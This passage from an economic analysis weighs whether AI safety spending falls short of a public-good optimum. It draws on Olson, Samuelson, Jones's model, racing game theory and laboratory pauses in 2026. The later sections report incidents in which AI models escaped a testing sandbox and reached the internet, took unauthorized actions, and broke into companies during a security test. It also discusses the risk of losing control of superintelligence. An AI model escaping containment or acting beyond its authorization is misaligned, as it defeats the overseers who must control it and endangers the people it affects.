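| 30 cents | 40 people at 0.75 | 100 people at 0.30 | No discernible difference |
| 1.2 cents | 4 people at 0.30 | 40 people at 0.03 | Low in both |

The first comparison supports Olson, and its group sizes are the closest to the number of leading AI developers. An earlier experiment by Isaac and Walker also supports him, because groups of 10 contributed less than groups of 4 when the larger size reduced the return per person. The other two comparisons give little evidence that splitting the benefit among more people affects contributions once groups are large or the return is already low.

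Some participants may have contributed in the hope that others would follow. At a return of 0.30, a person in a group of 4 who contributes one token breaks even only if the other three contribute an average of at least 0.78 tokens each. In a group of 100, the others need to contribute an average of only 0.02. Isaac and colleagues found that this required average helped predict contributions but did not explain all the results. For instance, it wrongly implied that raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 would increase contributions in the largest groups too.

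Contributions also tended to fall over time. In two ten-person groups that played 40 rounds, they fell from an average of 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%. In another ten-person group, which played 60 rounds, they fell more slowly, from 51% to 19.2%. The experiments are strong evidence against a general rule that people in larger groups free-ride more. They are weaker evidence about companies, which have shareholders, have much more money at stake, and may lose customers to a rival that contributes less.

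### Firms dividing a market and states sharing survival

Olson distinguished two kinds of shared good, though he did not apply the distinction to his general claim about group size. An exclusive good is limited, so one member's gain is another's loss, as when firms divide the sales available in a market at a high price. An inclusive good grows with the number of people who enjoy it, as when a lobby wins a tax cut for everyone in a trade. Whether a group of firms is exclusive or inclusive depends on which good it is pursuing.

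AI developers are an exclusive group when they benefit from safety through sales. If careful testing persuades more hospitals to use AI, the developers divide those hospitals' contracts among themselves, and a new developer takes some from the others. Each developer's share then falls roughly as 1/N, so the sequence 625, 100, 25 fits this case better. New developers may also enlarge the market, which would make the fall smaller.

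The same applies when developers hold back output to keep prices up. In Olson's simplified market, where production costs nothing, a firm with a quarter of the sales gains by holding back only if a 1% cut in the industry's output raises the price by at least 4%. A firm with a tenth of the sales needs a rise of at least 10%. As their market shares shrink, developers therefore have less commercial reason to pace themselves.

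An exclusive group also has trouble with firms that refuse to join. A firm outside the agreement can expand until it has taken all the sales that the others gave up, so the agreement often needs every firm. Each firm can then threaten to stay out unless it gets most of the gain. Olson allowed one exception for an outsider whose costs rise steeply as it expands, because it does less damage. A developer that could not get enough chips to serve its rivals' customers would be in this position.

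States that want to survive are an inclusive group. If a safety technique prevents a global disaster, India's survival takes nothing away from Brazil's, so the version in which each member gets the full benefit fits them better. A state that begins to fund safety research already stood to lose from a disaster, so its contribution can raise total funding without raising the amount that would be best for the world. Provision would be more likely to fall if one large state broke up into several small ones, since each would count only its own part of the benefit. Both versions assume that members are equal and choose separately, although states differ enormously in size and deal with each other repeatedly.

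The same states are an exclusive group when they compete for military or economic leadership, because only one can be ahead. A government may welcome another country's research on preventing disasters while trying to keep that country from being able to build the most capable systems. When the aim is survival and contributions add up, as in much research and testing, willing states can start without the others, because those that stay out do not take the benefit away. Willing states cannot proceed this way on weakest-link tasks such as guarding model weights.

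## Estimating how far safety effort falls short

The shortfalls in the earlier examples, such as ten developers making 1% of the best effort, come from invented numbers. Estimating a real shortfall requires knowing how much effort would be best for everyone and how much actors make now. Current effort can be counted, though nobody has counted it well. The best level of effort depends on how much people would gain from a lower risk, which they have a reason to understate if they expect to be charged for it.

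The economist Paul Samuelson stated the condition for the best level of a public good in 1954. With bread, each buyer stops when another loaf is worth no more to that buyer than its price. With a public good, everyone benefits from the same unit, so the unit's value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. The best level is where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the benefit of one more unit to the first person, n is the number of people, and MC is the cost of that unit. In the earlier two-developer example, the benefits of each piece of safety work added up to 8, more than its cost of 6, so both pieces were worth doing. If a third piece would bring the developers only 5 in total, they should stop at two. Olson's rule for the best level of a group's shared good is the same condition with the benefits already added up.

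Safety effort is too low if one more dollar spent on it would bring more than a dollar of benefit to everyone combined. An economist can therefore tell that effort is too low without knowing the best total amount.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies Samuelson's reasoning to testing advanced AI models, which keeps getting more expensive because each test stops distinguishing between models once they improve. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied too, partly because so much of its cost is upfront. Both papers imply a shortfall, but neither estimates its size.

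### What a lower risk of death is worth

One way to estimate the shortfall is to start with what people pay to avoid other risks of death, which economists often infer from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that raises their annual chance of dying by one in 10,000, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

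In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure of $10 million per life to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, Jones estimates that this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on reducing it.

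Jones compared the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. The Covid-19 response shows that a rich country will bear a large cost to avoid deaths, though Jones acknowledged that 4% may not have been the right amount. The comparison is also limited because the pandemic was short and was already killing people when the country responded.

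Neither calculation accounts for whether spending would reduce the risk. People might value the removal of a risk at $100,000 each and still be right to spend nothing if no amount of spending could reduce it.

### How spending lowers the risk in Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. Spending on safety leaves less to consume now but raises the chance of living out the rest of one's life. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best share satisfies

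s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first term, η, is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Average consumption was $56,000 in 2023, so *v* is about 180 for a life valued at $10 million. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, and the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

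In practice η changes as spending rises, because the easiest reductions come first. Jones therefore specified how the risk falls. If Y is total spending over the period, measured in years of GDP, his formula is equivalent to

δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × (1 − ξ)^Y

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would remove. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. No amount of spending can remove half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%.

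In Jones's baseline, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows his results when he changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
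| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Making spending more effective does not always justify spending more. When a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, the best share to spend is lower than in the baseline because less money removes most of that risk. The last row counts only one future population the size of today's, which is a cautious assumption. Jones valued each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, so including them triples the benefit.

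Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. He concludes from these runs that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight.

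### Counting the cost in every year

A simple check suggests that these shares are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model counts the full reduction in risk from ten years of spending, but only one year of lost consumption.

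In Jones's equation, charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% figure would then apply to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% figure to a risk of 5%. At his baseline risk of 1%, the best amount would be zero, as Jones found for a risk of 0.1%. Most of the runs with a risk below 2% would probably also give zero.

His conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than he assumed. Some experts do put the risk higher. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

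A simple calculation can show, without the model, how effective safety spending must be to be worthwhile. Spending 1% of US GDP for a year costs about $860 per American. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least about one in 12,000. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about one in 29,000. Nobody has measured the true reduction, so the case for spending this much depends heavily on how much it would lower the risk.

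### A cost-benefit case for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley were far more optimistic about what spending can achieve. They considered a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assumed the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

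They valued the benefit to Americans as follows:

1. With a world population of at most 9 billion, a global catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least five in nine. Lowering its chance by 0.1 points lowers an American's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
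4. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if the government counts only the benefits to Americans alive today. They would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley thought a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points was more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

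They made cautious choices at nearly every step except the most important one, their assumption about how much the package would reduce risk. That assumption implies that each dollar lowers an American's chance of death about twelve times as much as in Jones's baseline. They defended the 0.1 points as a low bar, asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That judgement covers three dangers together. The AI part of the package might cost up to $10 billion over the decade, and most of the rest would go on defence against pandemics, so the calculation doesn't show how much to spend on AI.

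Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction, which is closer to Samuelson's sum over every beneficiary. They concluded that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and that the world is alarmingly underinvesting in safety.

### What the world spends now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main donors, provides the best count of philanthropy. Its figures add up to about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, which is backed mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another $250 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025. Donors alone were therefore on course to spend more on AI safety in 2026 than Shulman and Thornley's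 package allowed for in an average year.

Many of these numbers are guesses. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reached its 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, $350 million, by doubling the amount for the first half of the year. It leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish, and it counts some money twice when one fund gives to another. It also omits Anthropic's 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, which Amodei has cited as a costly step, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That fund could be very large, but it might support causes other than AI safety.

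Laboratories disclose less. Anthropic did not disclose in its stock-market prospectus how much it has spent on safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. It did say that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that computing for training, research and internal use cost the company at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $0.36 billion, or $0.7 billion a year.

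This figure is rough. One week may not be typical, and "internal use" may include work that is not research. The figure excludes salaries, a large part of any research team's cost. It also depends on what the company counts as safety, and some of that work would have paid for itself through better products.

Firms' promises about safety are a poor substitute for accounts of what they spend on it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Even if it kept the pledge, that amount would be a much smaller share of the computing power it uses today. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these figures with a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than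 a fifth of that share, although the proposal is a recommendation, not an estimate of where benefits equal costs.

Government spending is the hardest to add up. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in safety grants from the US National Science Foundation, and Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Both figures date from 2023. Governments also pay for relevant work through defence, cybersecurity and university budgets that do not list AI safety separately.

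The philanthropic total for 2026 and the Anthropic estimate together come to about $2.5 billion. Spending by other laboratories and governments would add to this, but even $10 billion would be only about 0.03% of US GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In an August 2025 talk, Jones said a lower figure, a third of 1% or about $100 billion, was easy to justify. The targets are uncertain, but worldwide spending is well below both, and no plausible error in the counts would close the gap.

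### How much of the gap comes from free-riding between countries

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, compared what safety work would cost Americans with how much it would benefit them. A purely selfish United States would pay for any safety work whose benefits to Americans exceed its costs to them. If the United States doesn't pay for such work, ignoring the benefits to countries like India or Brazil cannot be the only reason.

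The United States also cannot be relying on safety work that other countries already supply, because the worldwide total is too small. If each country gets the full benefit of shared safety work, the total under free-riding between countries is still what the most willing country would choose alone. A total below that level must have other causes as well. A government could hold back for a while, hoping another will go first, but that doesn't explain why its own companies and citizens do so little.

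A company's private return explains part of this. Anthropic may seek a valuation of $2 trillion when it sells shares to the public. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing all of that is worth $2 billion to its owners as investors. By Shulman and Thornley's method, the same cut is worth $1.27 trillion to Americans before discounting, more than 600 times as much. A $100 billion project that achieved this cut would therefore be well worth funding for the country, but would cost the company far more than its owners gained. This gap exists within one country, where a government can tax, subsidise and regulate. Voters and officials may also doubt the danger, or expect the developers to deal with it.

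Free-riding between countries matters for more expensive projects. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States should not pay for it alone, because that reduction is worth $646 billion to the country, but a coalition that shared the cost would gain, so a treaty would help. If the same project cost $400 billion, the United States would not need to wait for a treaty.

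### Whether more money would buy more safety

The estimate depends on extra safety spending having an effect, and there is little direct evidence of how large that effect is. Anthropic describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear in its prospectus, according to The Indian Express.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumed steeply diminishing returns to computing power used for safety. In his model, half of a laboratory's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Even so, in a scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 14%. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit a forecasting group's judgement of what a pause would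 achieve, so the 14% follows from that judgement and is not independent evidence for it.

Samuelson's condition makes it easier to judge small increases. Doubling the $2.5 billion would cost about $7 per American if the United States paid for all of it. With a life valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers each American's chance of death by at least one in 1.4 million. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would need the money to remove less than one ten-thousandth of that risk. In Jones's baseline, the next few billion dollars would not reduce the risk by even that much, but in his formula the first billion is hardly more productive than the hundredth. A funder who can pick the best projects first should do better. The case for spending a few billion dollars more is therefore much stronger than the case for spending $310 billion.

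A shortage of people also limits how quickly spending could grow. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. The number is uncertain. A reader objected in the comments that it included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and the author said he might have overestimated the share of staff working on safety at some organisations. Still, $100 billion divided among 1,100 people is about $90 million each. A sudden increase that large would mostly raise salaries or draw in people with little relevant training.

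The shortage of researchers weakens the case for spending $100 billion next year more than the case for building up to it, because higher pay and more training places would bring in new researchers over several years. Some safety work, such as guarding model weights and buying computing time for tests, also needs few specialists. And many people with the right skills already work on making models more capable. Moving them to safety would also slow that work, which some people would see as a benefit and others as a drawback.

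Delay harms anyone who would have gained from better AI sooner. Jones's 2025 model leaves this out, because it takes the growth of AI as given and includes only the money. In an earlier study, which Jones summarised in his August 2025 talk, he asked what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for raising economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If its value falls slowly, they should accept a 33% risk. If its value falls faster, which Jones thinks is more realistic for most people, the limit is 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, people should accept a 25% risk even in the latter case, since more people would die during a delay.

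Growiec and Prettner put much less weight on lost growth. Their planner, with a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, might give up AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task if the danger of extinction could not be removed. Unlimited gains from growth could reverse this result, but only if extra consumption could keep making people better off without limit.

Gan's model suggests that a moderate delay might do fairly little harm. Halving the share of computing power used for capability research delays the final system by about four months in an 18-month scenario, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. Pacing deliberately delays benefits such as better medicine, whereas better tests and security need hardly delay them. A world that spends far too little on safety research could therefore still be pacing AI development too much or too little, and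 estimates of the funding shortfall do not show which.

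## Whether one power or firm would pay for safety alone

Some safety work is worth more to a single country than it costs, and that country has no need to wait for a treaty before paying for it. In Olson's terms, its presence makes the group privileged. His test compares that member's share of the benefit, F_i, with the cost as a fraction of the group's benefit:

F_i > C / V_g

In other words, the member must gain more than the whole cost.

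### Olson's test applied to extinction

Suppose a research project would cost $100 billion and lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, it would save 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million a life. Shulman and Thornley's figure of $1.27 trillion is lower mainly because they valued each life less and considered catastrophes that some people would survive.

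If all 8.2 billion people in the world valued their lives at $10 million, the project would be worth $82 trillion to humanity. The country's share of that value is about 4%, and the project would cost about 0.1% of it, so the country would gain far more than it spent. The table makes the same comparison for smaller countries and for a firm.

| Actor | Value of a 0.1-point cut in the risk | Would it pay $100 billion alone? |
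|---|---|---|
| Country of 340 million | $3.4 trillion | Yes |
| Country of 70 million | $700 billion | Yes |
| Country of 5 million | $50 billion | No |
| Shareholders of a firm worth $1 trillion | $1 billion | No |

The firm's shareholders would pay for the project only if it cost less than $1 billion. A disaster would also kill the firm's employees, but if the project lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, counting 5,000 employees at $10 million each adds only $50 million.

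A pause is even harder for a firm to justify, because its cost grows with the firm's value. If a pause lowers that value by 1%, the shareholders break even only if it also lowers their chance of losing everything by about one percentage point, whether the firm is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. A large firm might therefore fund a good deal of safety research out of self-interest and still refuse to slow down.

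Two countries that both pass the test could each wait for the other to pay. Suppose each values the project at $3.4 trillion and they decide separately. Each is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that the other waits equals the project's cost divided by its benefit, which is about 3% here. If both wait with that probability, the chance that neither pays is less than 0.1%. If the project cost $3 trillion, each would wait with a probability of 88%, and the chance that neither pays would be 78%. Waiting is therefore a serious danger only when the project costs nearly as much as it is worth to each country.

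If the test is right, the United States would already have paid for any project it knew of that was like the $100 billion one. But worldwide spending on AI safety is far below $100 billion, perhaps because officials doubt that any project would cut the risk by 0.1 points.

### The case that the leading powers are privileged

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the leading powers also have a selfish reason to hold back from building artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper responds to calls for a large American programme to build it before China does. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

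For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such a programme, which are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They conclude from these assumptions that racing would endanger the racing state itself in several ways.

One risk of racing to build superintelligence is war. A system that gave its owner a decisive advantage would have to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Another risk is loss of control. A system able to defeat the strongest armies could also destroy the country that built it, and the rapid progress needed to gain such a lead would leave little time to make it safe. Winning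 the race could also end a country's democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Restraint benefits a state by reducing some of these dangers, even if its rival presses ahead. A country without a superintelligence project gives nobody a reason to bomb its data centres, and its own officials cannot use one to seize power.

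Katzke and Futerman rely more on what happens when both states hold back. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state most wants mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| **A races** | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

In the paper's printed table, the state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 2. That would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's explanation, so the version here swaps the 2 and the 0.

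If B holds back, A gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by racing even if B held back. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, so A needs very little trust in B. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state, A would need to think B more likely than not to hold back.

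This is a strong argument for a treaty, but it does not make either state privileged. A privileged member contributes even when it expects nothing from the others, whereas state A will race if it is sure that state B will. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races despite the danger of extinction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. The United States therefore builds the system, because doing so carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back.

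Going ahead would halve the danger to the United States, but the rest of the world would want it to hold back. If China also had a 90% chance of keeping control, the risk of extinction would be only 2% if the United States held back, but 10% if it went ahead.

Katzke and Futerman propose verification as a remedy, so that each state could see whether the other was keeping its promise. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing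 power.

Events since then have made their optimism harder to share. The developers closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public, and a training run for next year's commercial product may also be a step towards it. An inspector would have trouble telling the two purposes apart. Even so, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

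### What one actor's restraint achieves

A country that pays for research gets the results whether or not anyone else contributes. But slowing its own AI development may achieve little if its rivals carry on, because pacing is close to a weakest-link good when several developers are near the frontier.

Suppose a one-year slowdown would cost the country of 340 million people $500 billion in delayed medicines and lost income. If every leading developer slowed down and the risk fell by 0.1 percentage points, the country would gain $3.4 trillion. If only its own developers slowed down and the risk fell by 0.01 percentage points, it would gain $340 billion, less than the cost. The country should slow down alone only if doing so would reduce the risk by at least 15% as much as a worldwide slowdown would. The same country can therefore gain from funding safety research alone but lose from slowing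 down alone, even though the risk it faces is the same.

The 15% threshold might be too pessimistic if each developer's systems pose a separate danger. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one stops for good, the total chance falls from about 3% to 2%, which removes about a third of the risk even if the other two continue. But a developer that pauses for a few weeks and then trains the same model has mostly delayed its 1% risk, unless it uses the time to make the model safer. Its customers may also move to a rival with worse safeguards.

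Amodei makes a version of this argument to explain why he won't stop altogether. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi, a frequent critic of Anthropic, replies that this seems to be an objection to America or Anthropic pausing alone. Amodei's argument leaves open whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company.

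### What the laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to hold back models whose dangers it could not yet guard against, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

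Olson's theory predicts this kind of change. A developer with a long lead can pause without being overtaken, so it gives up little and delays the most advanced systems, while a developer with no lead loses business and delays almost nothing. The revision also shows that a promise does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic had changed the policy before, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described in May 2025. In 2023 the company had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs it would test for, before it reached the third. It then released a model under the third level without setting out those warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company pointed out that it had defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

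Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed training in the months after version 3.0. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and they had to meet set security standards before they could go back. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) added that "neither is stopping".

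OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of most of its capable models after the internal model reached the internet. It said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind faster ones (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

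Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff earlier that month that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, and noted that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand had left it short of computing power. A company short of computing power may lose less from a training pause than it seems to, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. This makes the "competitive cost" harder to judge from outside, though it doesn't show that OpenAI paused for this reason.

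In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Unlike the earlier pauses, it was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one, according to Amodei. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

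Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A delay of that length could use up about 12% to 23% of the lead over China, or about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Smaller-scale research made up part of the lost time, however.

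The company also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety work during the wait. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated earlier in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI.

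The wait limits this only slightly. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every six months, the restriction would apply for about 8% of the year, and its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one his company has adopted alone, and to let an agency extend it. Reuters attributed the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. Amodei described the shorter wait as an experiment that the company may lengthen. If Reuters is right, the difference roughly shows how much longer the company would wait if its competitors had promised to wait too.

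Google kept releasing models in the same weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Customers who wanted a newer model could therefore find one while Anthropic and OpenAI held theirs back. Google had problems of its own, having reported in September that Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May. Its releases cannot have been a response to Anthropic's delay, which Amodei disclosed only on 30 November. They also don't show how fast Google was training its next models, because a model released in November finished training earlier.

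### Public benefit, self-protection or reputation

The laboratories may have paused to provide a public good at their own expense. They may also have been protecting themselves or improving their reputations. Reputation mattered especially to Anthropic because its shares had begun trading on 19 November.

Self-protection explains OpenAI's pauses well. Each followed an incident involving its own models, and another escape could have brought more lawsuits and investigations. The public also benefited from the pauses, but OpenAI had enough reason to stop for its own sake.

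It also explains much of what Anthropic did with its six weeks. The company built restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal its model weights, and it began replacing outside software with its own. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it also plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, which are mainly valuable to the company itself. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that this number was typical of the industry. If so, rivals have similar flaws that Anthropic's repairs do not fix.

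A rough calculation shows how large this private return could be. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put Anthropic's market value at about $1.63 trillion on 3 December. If a theft of its model weights would destroy a tenth of that value, lowering the chance of such a theft by one percentage point would be worth about $1.6 billion to shareholders, as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The return from better security is also more certain, since nobody knows how much six weeks of safety work changes the risk of extinction.

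Self-protection explains the rest of Anthropic's conduct less well. The 14-day wait does not make anything harder to steal. Work on alignment helps sell reliable products, but the company could have done more of it without postponing its next model. By pausing general releases, the company gives up sales that rivals can take, although it also reduces the chance that a customer will misuse a new model and expose it to claims for damages. These measures are the most likely to contribute something beyond the company's private interest. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice.

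Reputation could account for some of these steps too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a company under attack from former allies, including several prominent safety researchers who had broken with it. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Anthropic recruits many of its staff from people who care about safety, so winning back their respect would have commercial value.

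The motive of pleasing investors is harder to establish. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and a higher share price 11 days later did not increase that sum. The higher price did make the shares that founders and employees still held more valuable, and it would help the company raise money on better terms in future.

The share price jumped on the day of the announcement. Reuters reported a rise of about 10% during trading, to $101.10, and WPXI reported a closing price of $106.45, up 15.9%. The wider market explains little of this, since the Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.45% that day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)).

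The delay may not explain much of the rise either. The shares had begun to recover from their low of $73.85 on 25 November, and by the Friday before the essay they had closed 24% above it. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. On the Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) considered this the most important of several causes. The shares rose further to a record $122.18 on 3 December, when the company news in Reuters' *Anthropic plant KI-Labor* was a planned laboratory in India.

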